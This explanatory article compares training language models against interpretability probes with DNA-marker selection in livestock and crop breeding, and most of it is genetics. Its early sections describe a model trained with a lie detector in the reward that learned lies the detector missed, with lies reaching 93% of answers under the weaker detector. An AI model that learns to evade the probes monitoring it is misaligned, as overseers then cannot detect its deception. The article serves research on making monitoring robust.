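# Does Training a Model on Interpretability Signals Break the Signals? Evidence from Marker-Based Breeding and from Probe Training

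## What does it mean to train on an interpretability signal, and why compare it with breeding?

An interpretability signal is a reading of an AI model's internal state that helps estimate how the model is behaving, such as whether its answer is false. Developers mostly use these readings to monitor models. Some now also train on them, rewarding or penalising the model according to the reading, and it is unclear when a reading stays informative after such training. Plant and animal breeders have worked for decades with a problem that looks similar. They choose parents by DNA sites that only correlate with the genes they want, and the correlation tends to weaken as selection continues.

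### Activations, features and probes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning beforehand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Still, patterns in the activations often correspond to something a person can name, such as whether a request is harmful or a claim is true. Researchers call such a pattern a feature.

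A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score for one property. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of work between 2016 and 2019 in which researchers used probes to test whether a layer's activations encoded properties such as syntactic category or sentence length.

Fitting a probe takes labelled examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how they did it for requests that seek help with cyberattacks. They gathered texts with a label on each, attack or harmless, ran every text through Google's Gemini model and saved the activations from one layer near the middle. An optimiser then adjusted the probe's weights until its scores matched the labels as closely as possible. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has one weight for each number in the list. If w stands for the weights, xⱼ for the activations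 at token j and n for the number of tokens, then

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

which is a weighted sum, averaged over the text. A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Only the probe's weights change in all this; the model stays as it was. Running a probe also costs very little, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. The best probes of Kramár and colleagues did about as well as a full language model reading the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

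A probe picks up a correlation. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that a successful probe does not establish a causal relation between the feature and the activations. If the lies in the labelled set all happen to be short, a "dishonesty" probe may partly detect shortness, and its score on similar examples would not show this.

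The usual measure of a probe is its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that the probe ranks negative cases above positive ones more often than the reverse. Only the order of the scores matters, not how far apart they are. University of Virginia Library's *ROC Curves and AUC for Models Used for Binary Classification* illustrates this with two flood forecasts, one that gives every house either 0.51 or 0.49 and one that ranges from 0.99 down to 0.01. Both rank every flooded house above every dry one, so both have an AUC of 1. An AUC also depends on the cases used to measure it. Probes that Kramár and colleagues fitted on short texts did poorly on long ones, and a model that is trained further will write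 texts and compute activations unlike those in the original set.

### From watching a model to training it

The Gemini probes are used only for monitoring. They score what users send, and the system can step in when a score passes the threshold. The scores are not used to update the model's weights, so the model does not adapt to the probes, although attackers may.

This changes once the score enters training. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay on whether researchers should study this, distinguishes several ways to do it. A developer can add the score to the loss, which training minimizes, and differentiate through the probe. The gradient then shows precisely how to change the activations to lower the score. Or the developer can use reinforcement learning, in which the model (now called the policy) writes sample outputs (rollouts) and training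 makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. If the developer uses the probe score only in the reward, no gradient passes through the probe, and training has to find what lowers the score by trial and error.

There are two decent reasons to train on an interpretability signal. The first is that activations can reveal bad behaviour, such as dishonesty, that outputs alone do not, as *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) argues. The second is that it can be cheaper. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Goodfire trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to make fewer false claims. Checking claims properly required a larger model to look them up on the web. Goodfire's researchers trained probes to predict the larger model's verdicts and used the probes as the reward, at about a ninetieth of the cost per rewarded correction. Goodfire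 estimates that some 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500, which would have paid for three to five steps with the larger model as judge. With the probes running alongside it, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original.

Suppose a developer has a probe for dishonesty and penalises the model whenever the probe fires. The model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by lying in a way that does not set off the probe. Since neither is penalised, which one training produces depends on which is easier to reach and on what else the reward favours.

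Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, got both results from one set-up. Their 65,000 examples each pair a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has. They fitted a linear lie detector on 5% of the examples and used it when labelling the rest for training. A lie the detector missed was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a lie it caught −1. After reinforcement learning, 8% of the model's answers were lies when the detector caught 95% of lies, and 93% were lies when it caught 57%.

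Under those rewards, if the detector catches a share p of lies, a lie picked at random earns an average of 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p. Even against the weak detector, which caught 57% of lies, that average is only 0.29 points, well below the 1 point for telling the truth. Training led the model to a particular kind of lie that the detector missed, which earned more than the truth.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) distinguish this exploitation of a probe's existing errors from a shift in the activations, which gives the probe new errors. Both cause decoupling, the loss of the statistical link between a signal and the behaviour it was supposed to track.

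### Selecting on markers

Breeders have made fast progress without DNA on traits that are easy to measure. Johnsson (2023), a review of genomics in animal breeding, cites a comparison of broiler chickens on the same feed. At eight weeks, birds with 1957 genetics weighed 0.9 kg and birds with 2005 genetics weighed 4.2 kg, and DNA markers had no part in the difference. Other traits are slow or costly to measure. A dairy bull gives no milk, so a breeder who wants to measure his genetic merit for milk production must wait until his daughters produce milk. But the breeder can read the bull's DNA from a tissue sample while he is still a calf.

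The breeder cares about the bull's breeding value, the part of his genetic merit that he passes on to his offspring on average. Breeding value depends on causal loci, the DNA sites that themselves change the trait, which geneticists call quantitative trait loci (QTL). A trait such as milk yield has many of these, mostly with small effects and at unknown positions. A marker is a DNA site that is easy to read and helps to predict the trait, whether or not the site affects the trait. Markers work because of linkage disequilibrium (LD), which *Linkage disequilibrium patterns and persistence of phase* defines as a non-random association between variants at different sites. Animals with one variant at the marker carry the favourable variant at a causal locus more often than expected by chance, typically because the two sites lie close together and were inherited together from the same ancestors.

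The first programmes used one or a few markers at a time. They worked well against some harmful variants of large effect, such as the one that causes malignant hyperthermia in pigs. Genomic selection, which Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard described in full in 2001, uses markers across the whole genome at once. Breeders start with a reference population, a set of individuals with both marker data and measured traits, and use it to estimate how much each marker variant raises or lowers a trait. They then predict the breeding value of a young animal with no trait record by adding up the estimates for the variants it carries. Genomic selection assumes that every causal locus is in strong LD with at least one marker (Rabier, Barre and colleagues, 2016, *On the Accuracy of Genomic Selection*). The method's accuracy is the correlation between predicted and true breeding value. Johnsson reports that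 genomics raised the accuracy of selection by 50% for several pig traits, and breeders achieved this without assuming anything about what any marker does.

A breeder's marker-based score closely resembles a probe. Both are weighted sums of easily obtained readings, with weights fitted by regression on labelled cases, and both replace a measurement that is impractical to make every time. Both must also work on later cases than those used to fit the weights. Breeders generally predict each new generation from the markers and records of its ancestors, as *A study of Genomic Prediction across Generations of Two Korean Pig Populations* notes. Similarly, a developer may fit a probe to a model before training and apply it to the model that training produces.

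Early on, breeders hoped to estimate the marker effects once and then stop measuring difficult traits altogether. *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations*, a study of laying hens, reports that those hopes "appear unrealistic". In the simulations of *Long-term response to genomic selection*, accuracy averaged 0.63 in the reference population and lay between 0.07 and 0.16 after ten generations of selection. Some of this decline would happen without selection, because chromosomes recombine in every generation. But *Effects of preselection of genotyped animals on reliability and bias* cites simulations in which accuracy fell slowly under random mating and faster under selection. Selecting on the predictions seems to make them lose accuracy faster, which makes breeding interesting to someone who wants to train on a probe.

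### The correspondence, and what "break" could mean

| Role | In breeding | In model training |
|---|---|---|
| What people want to change | Trait, such as milk yield | Behaviour, such as dishonesty |
| Cheap reading | Marker | Probe reading |
| What produces the trait or behaviour | Causal loci | The model's internal computation |
| Why the reading predicts anything | LD between marker and causal locus | Correlation between activations and behaviour |
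| Cases that supply the weights | Reference population | Labelled examples |
| Pressure on the reading | Selection of parents | Training pressure, through loss or reward |
| Costly direct check | Field measurement | Ground-truth labels |
| Quality of the prediction | Accuracy (chance is 0) | AUC (chance is 0.5) |

This mapping is a hypothesis, and some of its rows are more reliable than others. Field measurements and ground-truth labels serve nearly the same purpose. The row on pressure is much less reliable, because a breeder selects among existing animals, whereas training changes the model itself, sometimes with a gradient backpropagated through the probe, and breeding has no equivalent of that gradient.

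It also matters what one means by a signal breaking, because people use the word for at least three different things.

In the narrowest sense, a signal breaks when the probe used in training no longer distinguishes good outputs from bad. This failure can be partial. In the 93% case of Cundy and Gleave, nearly all the model's answers scored below the detector's threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those answers but raised more false alarms.

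The failure is more serious if a new probe, fitted to the trained model's activations with newly collected labels, also cannot read the property. The failure of one probe is poor evidence for this. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used reward to train a model to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which looks as if the model had hidden the truth. But a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. With allies, the true bit and the answer the task called for are always identical, so the first probe could not distinguish them. This was an easy case because the prompt states the bit outright, and the model had not been trained against a probe. It still shows how much the results of an old probe and a new one can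 differ on the same model.

In the remaining sense, which concerns the behaviour rather than the probe, the score keeps improving while the behaviour stops improving or gets worse. Detecting this requires a held-out measure, which is a check on the behaviour that isn't used in training. Cundy and Gleave used a separate language model to classify answers as deceptive or not, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Without a check like this, their model that lied 93% of the time would have looked successful, because its answers rarely set off the detector.

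These failures can occur separately. One commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* lists three possible outcomes of training on a probe: the model's representations stay the same and its behaviour improves, the representations shift but a refitted probe still works, or they shift and refitting no longer helps. This list covers what happens to the probe, but not how the model behaves in the last two cases. A model could well become more honest while its activations drift away from the old probe.

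How bad each failure is depends on what the signal was for. A breeder who has gained the extra milk does not much mind that a marker is no longer useful, as long as new measurements can supply new estimates. A developer whose model is honest but whose probe no longer works is in a similar position. But some researchers hope to keep interpretability as a test set, an independent check on models after training. For that purpose, a model on which no newly trained probe works may be worse than a model that still lies and gets caught.

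## How does selecting on a DNA marker improve a trait?

Selecting on a marker that has no effect on milk yield can still raise milk yield if the marker is in linkage disequilibrium (LD) with a causal locus. The gain depends on how strong this association is among the animals the breeder chooses from.

### Measuring linkage disequilibrium

Call the marker variant A and the favourable variant at the causal locus B. Let p(A) and p(B) be the shares of chromosomes in the population that carry each one, and p(AB) the share that carry both. If the two were independent, p(AB) would equal p(A)p(B). LD is the departure from this:

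D = p(AB) − p(A)p(B)

Suppose 40% of chromosomes carry A, 30% carry B and 24% carry both. If A and B were independent, 12% would carry both, so D is 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12. Of the chromosomes with A, 60% also have B, compared with 10% of those without A, so a breeder who reads the marker can better predict which allele is at the causal locus.

D also depends on how common the variants are, which makes it awkward to compare between pairs of sites. Geneticists therefore often use the squared correlation:

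r² = D² / [p(A)(1 − p(A)) · p(B)(1 − p(B))]

It is 0 if the sites are independent and 1 if each perfectly predicts the other. In the example it is 0.29, so the marker accounts for 29% of the variance at the causal locus.

Dekkers and van der Werf, in *Strategies, limitations and opportunities for marker-assisted selection in livestock*, list mutation, drift, selection and crossing as the main causes of LD. A mutation first appears on a single chromosome, and descendants who inherit it tend to inherit the neighbouring variants too. In a small population, chance (drift) makes some combinations of variants common and eliminates others. Selection for a favourable variant also spreads the variants near it. Crossing can create LD even between sites on different chromosomes. For example, suppose variants A and B are independent within each of two breeds, but both have a frequency of 90% in one breed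 and 10% in the other. In an equal mixture of the breeds, 41% of the sets of chromosomes carry both variants, compared with the 25% expected if they were independent.

Recombination gradually breaks up these associations, more slowly for sites that are close together, so how far LD extends along a chromosome depends on the population's history. Dekkers and van der Werf cite studies that found LD over more than 5 centimorgans in Dutch Holstein cattle but generally over less than 1 centimorgan in humans. (Sites one centimorgan apart have about a 1% chance of recombining in each generation.) Long-range LD lets breeders cover the genome with fewer markers, but it also makes causal loci harder to find, because markers some distance from a causal locus are associated with the trait too.

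Even at closely spaced sites, the direction of the association can differ between families. If a bull has A and B together on one chromosome and neither on its partner, and the two sites recombine in 10% of his sperm, then 45% of his sperm carry both variants and 45% carry neither, so D is 0.20 and the correlation is 0.8. If another bull has A on one chromosome and B on the partner, D among his sperm is −0.20, and A indicates the unfavourable variant. D is zero when the two families are pooled. Even with a very accurate estimate of the marker's effect from the first bull's offspring, a breeder could worsen the trait by selecting on the marker among the second bull's offspring.

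### From correlation to gain

Breeders predict the gain from one generation of selection with the formula

R = i · r · σ_A

Here R is the change in the average breeding value, and σ_A, the genetic standard deviation, is the spread of breeding values among the candidates. The selection intensity i is how far the chosen parents' average score lies above the candidates' average, in standard deviations of the score. The accuracy r is the correlation between score and breeding value. (Breeders use the letter r for this and for the correlation in LD, but the two are different quantities.)

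If the chosen parents score i standard deviations above average, their breeding values are on average only r × i standard deviations above average, because the score is an imperfect guide. Their offspring inherit this advantage. A breeder who keeps the top 10% of candidates has an i of 1.755. If r is 0.6 and σ_A for milk yield is 500 kg, the next generation should give about 527 kg more milk, provided the breeder chooses both mothers and fathers this way.

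The formula also gives the accuracy of selection when the gain is known. Jannink (2010), in *Dynamics of long-term genomic selection*, simulated barley breeding and divided each generation's gain by i·σ_A to find the accuracy achieved.

In this formula, r is the correlation between score and breeding value among the present candidates. How well the score predicted breeding values in the reference population, or in last year's calves, is evidence about r today but does not itself affect R. Decoupling is a fall in r. If r reaches zero, stricter selection gains nothing, and if r is negative, stricter selection does more damage. Breeders do not always check whether a marker is still predictive in the candidates they are selecting. Platten, Cobb and Zantua (2019), in *Criteria for evaluating molecular markers*, complain that most reports on markers for plant breeding concern markers derived from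 the population used to find the locus, and that very few studies examine whether those markers are reliable in other genetic backgrounds.

### When a marker beats a measurement

Lande and Thompson (1990), in *Efficiency of Marker-Assisted Selection in the Improvement of Quantitative Traits*, worked out how much breeders could gain by adding markers to ordinary selection on the trait. The simplest case is a choice between the two. A breeder who measures the trait itself gets an accuracy of √h², where h² is the heritability, the share of the variance in the measured trait that comes from differences in breeding value. If markers explain a share p of the additive genetic variance (the variance in breeding values), and the breeder knows their effects exactly, selecting on them has an accuracy of √p. With the same intensity and the same σ_A, the gain from markers relative to the gain from measurement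 is

√p / √h² = √(p/h²)

Suppose markers explain 30% of the additive variance. For a trait with a heritability of 0.1, selecting only on the markers produces √3, or 1.73, times as much progress as selecting on the measured trait. At a heritability of 0.5, it produces only 0.77 times as much. The markers are equally good in both cases, but an animal's own measurement is a better guide to its genes when heritability is higher.

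If reading DNA lets the breeder choose parents in half the time, a ratio of 0.77 per generation becomes 1.55 per year.

*Identification of QTLs with effects on seed coat appearance in cowpea* reports calculated efficiencies of 0.59 to 1.26 for selection on markers alone, across traits with a heritability of about 0.63. Where the efficiency was highest, a single locus accounted for nearly all the additive variance. Since p cannot exceed 1, a ratio of 1.26 is close to the maximum for this heritability.

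A breeder with both kinds of information need not choose. Lande and Thompson combined them in an index, a weighted sum of the marker score and the measured trait. As Dekkers and Settar (2004), in *Long-term Selection with Known Quantitative Trait Loci*, give the result, the gain relative to measurement alone is

√[p/h² + (1 − p)²/(1 − p·h²)]

When p is 0.3, this ratio is 1.87 for a trait with a heritability of 0.1 and 1.08 for a trait with a heritability of 0.5. Adding markers therefore nearly doubles progress on the low-heritability trait, which is hard to select for, but adds only 8% on the other.

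These ratios hold for one generation, and the index that is best over one generation may not be best over ten. Dekkers and Settar modelled a trait with one known causal locus of very large effect and many unknown background genes of small effect. The breeder reads the causal locus directly, so LD plays no part. Selection with the index was ahead at first, but by the fifth generation selection on the measured trait alone had produced more total gain. The index weights the known locus so heavily that the parents it picks have worse background genes. The population never makes up that loss if there are infinitely many background genes, but with only ten it makes up much of it by generation 15.

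### Why a few markers were not enough

The theory raised high expectations, but Dekkers and van der Werf, citing a 2004 review by Dekkers, report that livestock breeders had made limited use of marker-assisted selection by then. The main reason was that p turned out to be small. *Bases for Genomic Prediction* (Legarra, Lourenco and Vitezica, 2024) explains that thousands of genes with small effects determine most traits of interest, and that only a few genes seem to contribute more than 1% of the genetic variation in any one of these traits.

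Suppose a breeder has found ten causal loci that each account for 1% of the genetic variance, and has a perfect marker for each. Then p is 0.1, and at a heritability of 0.5, selecting on the markers alone gives 45% as much progress as selecting on the measured trait. If the markers have an r² of only 0.29 with their loci, as in the earlier example, the figure drops to 24%.

Breeders also overestimated the effects of the markers they found. For example, a marker might have a true effect of 1 kg in a study whose estimates have a standard error of 1 kg. If the researchers keep only markers with an estimated effect above 2 kg, they will miss this one about five times out of six. When they find it, the estimate will average 2.5 kg, because it passes the threshold only when chance has inflated it. Geneticists call this overestimation the Beavis effect, or the winner's curse. It helps to explain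 why, as Legarra and colleagues report, researchers often could not find the same loci in repeat studies or other populations.

An index built on inflated estimates gives the markers too much weight and the animal's own record too little. *Optimal weighting of information in marker-assisted selection* attributes part of this problem to how earlier work set the weights. That work counted all the trait variance that the markers explained as genetic, although researchers had picked those markers because they explained a lot of it. Lande and Thompson had been aware of the statistical limits. They thought that marker-assisted selection could substantially increase efficiency after a cross between selected lines, which creates extensive LD, but would require records on a few hundred to a few thousand individuals.

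*Optimizing the selection of quantitative traits in plant breeding using simulation* concludes from early simulations that selection on a few markers was effective for traits with few causal loci, such as disease resistance, but not for yield.

### Estimating every effect at once

If thousands of loci affect a trait, a breeder can use genomic selection, which estimates all the marker effects together instead of trying to pick out the important loci. Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard (2001), in *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps*, tested this on a simulated genome of 1,000 centimorgans with a marker every centimorgan. They combined neighbouring markers into haplotypes (sets of variants on the same stretch of chromosome), which gave about 50,000 effects to estimate from a limited number of trait records.

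Ordinary least squares cannot estimate all the marker effects at once, because with more unknowns than records, infinitely many solutions fit the data equally well. When Meuwissen and colleagues kept only the biggest effects, as in the older approach, the winner's curse made the estimates too large, and the accuracy in the offspring of the recorded animals was 0.32. A method that kept every effect and shrank them all towards zero had an accuracy of 0.73.

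The version of that method for single markers is ridge regression. Let yᵢ be the trait record of animal i, μ the average, and xᵢⱼ the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of a given variant that the animal carries at marker j. Ridge regression chooses the marker effects βⱼ that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − μ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

The left-hand part measures how badly the effects fit the records. The right-hand part penalises large effects, so a marker gets a large effect only if the records strongly support it. The constant λ is the variance in the records that the markers don't explain, divided by the variance of the marker effects. Noisier records make λ larger, which shrinks the estimates more.

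Ridge regression assumes that all marker effects come from one distribution, with the same variance. If 20 markers are in LD with one causal locus, ridge regression tends to spread the effect of the locus over all 20. Other models assume that most markers have no effect. *A fast algorithm for BayesB type of prediction* (Meuwissen, Solberg and colleagues, 2009) describes one of these, BayesB, which gives many markers an effect of exactly zero and draws the other effects from a distribution that allows a few large values. BayesB can therefore concentrate the effect of a locus on the markers that track it best.

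In the 2001 simulation, Bayesian methods that let the variance differ along the genome raised the accuracy from 0.73 to 0.85. Their advantage depends on the trait. Jannink gave barley 100 causal loci that contributed equally to the variance, and found almost no difference in gain between ridge regression and a model in which many markers had no effect. In the laying hens of *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations*, a model of this second kind estimated that 88% to 99% of markers had no effect, depending on the trait. All the marker-based methods, including the equivalent of ridge regression, had their largest advantage over pedigree-based prediction in traits where that share was high. These traits probably have fewer causal loci.

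Breeders could not choose young cattle this way until about eight years after the 2001 paper, when a chip that reads some 54,000 cattle markers became available. Legarra and colleagues report that in 2009, genomic predictions in American dairy breeding ranked a Holstein bull named Freddie as the best young genotyped bull in the world, although none of his daughters had yet produced milk. In 2012, his daughters' milk records confirmed the ranking. One bull is weak evidence, however, and the early gains in accuracy were well below those in the simulations. The gains grew with the number of genotyped bulls in the reference population, from 6 points with 1,151 bulls to 20 points with 3,576.

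### LD or family relationship?

Genomic BLUP (best linear unbiased prediction) gives the same predictions as ridge regression on markers without estimating marker effects. It compares the candidate's DNA with that of every animal in the reference population, then predicts the candidate's breeding value from those animals' trait records, with weights that depend on how similar the animals are. Johnsson describes two ways to think about genomic prediction, as adding up the contributions of all parts of the genome or as measuring more precisely how closely animals are related.

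This equivalence points to a second source of accuracy, family relationships. Close relatives share long stretches of DNA on every chromosome, so markers can identify an animal's relatives even if no marker is in LD with a causal locus. If the relatives have good records, the animal probably has a good breeding value. Researchers originally attributed all of the accuracy to LD. In 2007, Habier, Fernando and Dekkers showed that markers also capture family relationships, and divided the accuracy of genomic predictions into a part due to LD and a remainder due to relationships.

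*Genomic BLUP Decoded* (Habier, Fernando and Garrick, 2013) separated the sources of accuracy by simulating dairy cattle with a reference population of 1,001 animals. In one version, each candidate had seven half-siblings in that population, but all the causal loci were on chromosomes without markers, so no marker could be in LD with them. The predictions still had an accuracy of 0.22. When the markers were in LD with the causal loci but the candidates had no relatives in the reference population, the accuracy was 0.47. With both LD and relatives, it was 0.56.

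The same simulations included a further source, cosegregation, in which a parent passes on nearby sites together. Cosegregation made the marker in the earlier example informative within each bull's family, even though the marker was useless across the two families. It added little in the dairy cattle, whose families were small. In simulated maize, where each candidate had 30 close relatives in a reference population of 450, relationships alone gave an accuracy of 0.56. Cosegregation raised this by 0.09, and LD added only a little more.

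The accuracies from the separate sources do not simply add up, because LD and relatives partly supply the same information. Habier and colleagues warn that crediting LD with all the accuracy it can achieve alone, and relationships only with the remainder, can underestimate how much the predictions depend on relationships. *The Four Horsemen Of Genomicalypse* adds that geneticists do not agree on what "relationship" means and lack good tools for measuring LD among many sites at once.

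How far a breeder can trust a prediction depends heavily on whether its accuracy comes from LD or from family relationships. In simulations by Clark and colleagues (2012, *The importance of information on relatives*), genomic predictions had an accuracy of 0.57 for candidates closely related to the reference population, 0.41 for distant relatives and 0.34 for unrelated animals. Predictions from a shallow pedigree had an accuracy of 0.39 for close relatives and zero for the other two groups. A breeder who tested genomic predictions only on close relatives might attribute the full 0.57 to LD. The part due to LD lasts longer than the part due to relationships, because relationships to the original reference population become more distant with every mating.

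With more data, prediction relies more on LD and less on family relationships. When Habier and colleagues enlarged the dairy reference population from 98 animals to 1,995, the advantage of having relatives in it shrank from 0.21 to 0.05. The balance also depends on the statistical method. They cite an extreme case in which the causal loci were among the markers and no sites were in LD with each other. BayesB identified the causal loci and predicted well. Genomic BLUP spread their effects across the other markers, and as the number of markers grew, its accuracy fell towards that of prediction from a pedigree.

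## Why does a marker lose accuracy under selection?

Suppose a marker-based score has an accuracy of 0.70 and a breeder keeps the top 10% of candidates. Among those kept, its accuracy is only about 0.37, even though no chromosome has recombined and every marker is as closely associated with its causal locus as before. Accuracy can also fall because recombination has separated the markers from the causal loci, in which case the markers no longer track the trait.

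Any fall in accuracy reduces the gain from the next round of selection, but a fall is decoupling in the strict sense only if the link between marker and trait has weakened. Accuracy can also fall because selection has used up variation that the marker predicted well.

### Recombination

When an animal makes a sperm or egg cell, its two copies of each chromosome exchange segments. Let c be the recombination rate between a marker and a causal locus, which is the chance that the cell receives its marker variant from one copy and its causal variant from the other. With probability 1 − c this does not happen, and the cell carries both A and B with the same probability as a parental chromosome, p(AB). With probability c, the two variants come from different copies. In a large population that mates at random, those copies are independent draws, so the probability of getting both A and B is p(A)p(B).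 In the next generation, then,

p′(AB) = (1 − c)p(AB) + c·p(A)p(B)

Subtracting p(A)p(B) from both sides leaves D′ = (1 − c)D, and after t generations

D_t = D₀(1 − c)^t

| Recombination rate c | Share of D left after 10 generations |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 (for example, different chromosomes) | 0.001 |

In the earlier example, the correlation between marker and causal locus started at 0.53, so the marker accounted for 29% of the variance at the causal locus. If the variants keep the same frequencies, the correlation falls in proportion to D. After ten generations with c at 0.01, the correlation is 0.48 and the marker accounts for 23% of the variance. With c at 0.10, the correlation is 0.19 and the marker accounts for 3%.

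This kind of calculation assumes, among other things, that variant frequencies stay constant (*Linkage disequilibrium measures for fine-scale mapping of disease loci are revisited*). Selection changes those frequencies, so in a breeding programme the formula isolates one cause of the lost accuracy but does not predict the total loss.

In this form of decoupling, the causal locus still varies and still affects the trait, but the marker predicts it less accurately, and the weight that the breeder estimated in the reference population is now too large. Cuyabano, Boichard and Gondro (2022), in *Measures to quantify the accuracy and the erosion*, call this process erosion, and include changes in variant frequencies in it. They consider measuring erosion at a single marker an unsolved problem, and instead use all markers together to compute one "genomic correlation" between the reference population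 and the candidates. In their simulation, this correlation was 0.49 for candidates one generation away, 0.42 after five generations and 0.33 after ten.

They also derive a ceiling on the correlation between predictions and the measured trait. For a trait with a heritability of 0.5, the ceiling is 0.71 without erosion and falls to 0.41, 0.35 and 0.28 with the three genomic correlations above. Recombination between close neighbours is too slow to explain such a large first drop, since a marker with a c of 0.01 keeps 99% of its D after one generation.

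### Distance from the reference population

The part of accuracy that comes from family relationships fades faster. A prediction based only on a pedigree gives each animal the average of its parents' predicted breeding values, and averaging two independent predictions halves their variance. Under random mating, the variance in true breeding values stays about the same, so the prediction's reliability (its squared accuracy) roughly halves with each generation that passes without new records.

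Gorjanc, Bijma and Hickey (2015), in *Reliability of pedigree-based and genomic evaluations in selected populations*, simulated a population modelled on Holstein cattle. They used trait records on 5,000 males from five generations to predict the breeding values of animals in the next five, which had no records. When parents were a random sample, the reliability of pedigree predictions fell from 29% in the first of those generations to 11% in the second and 2% in the fifth. The reliability of marker predictions fell only from 70% to 56%, because they also relied on linkage disequilibrium (LD).

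Accuracy can also decline without selection. In *Effect of Genetic Architecture and Partitioning of Training Population*, Dutta, Wilmot and colleagues (2026) simulated ten generations of random mating and predicted the tenth from each of three earlier blocks of 3,000 animals. Accuracy was lowest when the reference population was generations 1 to 3 and highest when it was generations 7 to 9. Recombination and distance both contribute to this pattern, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

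In the maize simulations in *Genomic prediction in hybrid breeding* (Melchinger and Frisch, 2023), accuracy fell by about 40% in the first round of selection after each estimation of marker effects, and by about 20% in each later round. Melchinger and Frisch adopt an explanation from earlier simulations by Müller and colleagues, that relationships supply most of the accuracy at first and LD supplies most of it once the relationships have faded. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the simulated programmes also selected intensely in every round, and selection lowers accuracy in other ways.

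A loss of this kind makes the score a worse predictor of the trait, but it does not necessarily mean that the markers have stopped tracking the trait. The lost accuracy never depended on LD, so a breeder who measured LD between markers and causal loci could find that LD intact.

### Fixation

A marker becomes fixed when every individual carries the same variant. It then adds the same amount to every candidate's score, so it cannot help rank them. It becomes less useful well before then. A marker with effect β contributes 2p(1 − p)β² to the variance of the scores, where p is the frequency of one variant. If selection raises p from 0.5 to 0.9, the contribution falls by 64%.

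If the favourable variant at the causal locus has become fixed too, selection has achieved its aim there. Every animal has the better variant, so the locus no longer causes differences between animals for the marker to predict.

But the marker may become fixed first. In the earlier example, 40% of chromosomes carried A, and 60% of those also carried B. If the breeder selects for A until every chromosome carries it, and no recombination occurs, the frequency of B doubles from 30% to 60% and then stops rising. The other 40% of chromosomes still lack B, but the marker no longer distinguishes them because every chromosome carries A, so D is zero even without recombination.

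A breeder with thousands of markers can still use others nearby, but they will usually be farther from the causal locus. Jannink measured this in barley simulations that began with a marker about every 1.2 centimorgans. For each causal locus that still varied, he recorded its recombination rate with the closest marker that still varied and its highest correlation with any marker. As selection fixed the nearby markers, the closest remaining ones were farther away, so recombination eroded their associations with the causal loci faster. By the formula above, relying on a marker with a c of 0.10 instead of 0.01 reduces the share of D left after ten generations from 90% to 35%. Selection therefore speeds up the loss of association between markers and causal loci, even though it does not change the recombination rate between any two sites.

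In these simulations, the average correlation between causal loci and their best markers began to fall quickly after about the eighth season. Selecting on markers also fixed them faster than selecting on the measured trait, even after allowing for the higher rate of inbreeding. When Jannink gave extra weight to rare favourable marker variants, markers stayed variable for longer, and the correlation fell later and only mildly.

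In his results, the average correlation between causal loci and markers rose slightly in the first generation of selection. It rose because some rare variants with weak LD to every marker had disappeared from the population, so their loci no longer counted in the average. Anyone monitoring LD could mistake this for an improvement in the markers, even though many of the favourable variants lost in that generation can never contribute to later gains.

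### The Bulmer effect

Selection reduces the variance in breeding values even if no variant becomes fixed. An animal with an unfavourable variant at one locus is unlikely to be selected unless it has favourable variants at others. Favourable variants at different loci therefore become negatively associated among the selected parents, even when the loci are on different chromosomes.

A two-locus example in *Emerging issues in genomic selection* shows how this happens even when selection favours the combination of both good variants most. The combinations ab, aB, Ab and AB start at 25% each and reproduce in the proportions 1 − s, 1, 1 and 1 + s. If s is 0.4, their shares become 15%, 25%, 25% and 35%. A and B now each have a frequency of 60%, so AB would make up 36% if they were independent. It actually makes up 35%, so D is −0.01.

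The variance of a sum equals the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariances. Negative associations make those covariances negative, so breeding values vary less than the individual loci would suggest. Geneticists call this loss of variance the Bulmer effect. Bulmer (1974), in *Linkage disequilibrium and genetic variability*, restates his result from 1971 for a trait with very many unlinked loci. Let d_t be the contribution of these associations to the genetic variance in generation t, h² the heritability, and ΔV the change that selection causes in the variance of the measured trait among parents. Then

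d_{t+1} = ½d_t + ½h⁴ΔV

ΔV is normally negative. Each generation, recombination halves the existing ΔV and selection adds a new contribution. If a breeder keeps the top 20% by measured trait every generation and the heritability starts at 0.5, the genetic variance settles about 25% below its original level. If selection stops, ΔV shrinks toward zero, and only about 3% of it remains after five generations.

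Linkage makes the effect larger and longer-lasting. Bulmer estimates that the harmonic mean of the recombination rates between loci is about 0.1 in fruit flies, which have few chromosomes and no recombination in males. With that value, the same selection would remove about 55% of the genetic variance. So recombination hurts a breeder by weakening the associations that make markers informative, but helps by breaking up the negative associations that reduce variance.

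The effect also appears in real livestock. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* cites an analysis of about 1.8 million milk records from Manech Tête Rousse dairy sheep, in which genetic variance among females fell by about 13%, mostly because of the Bulmer effect.

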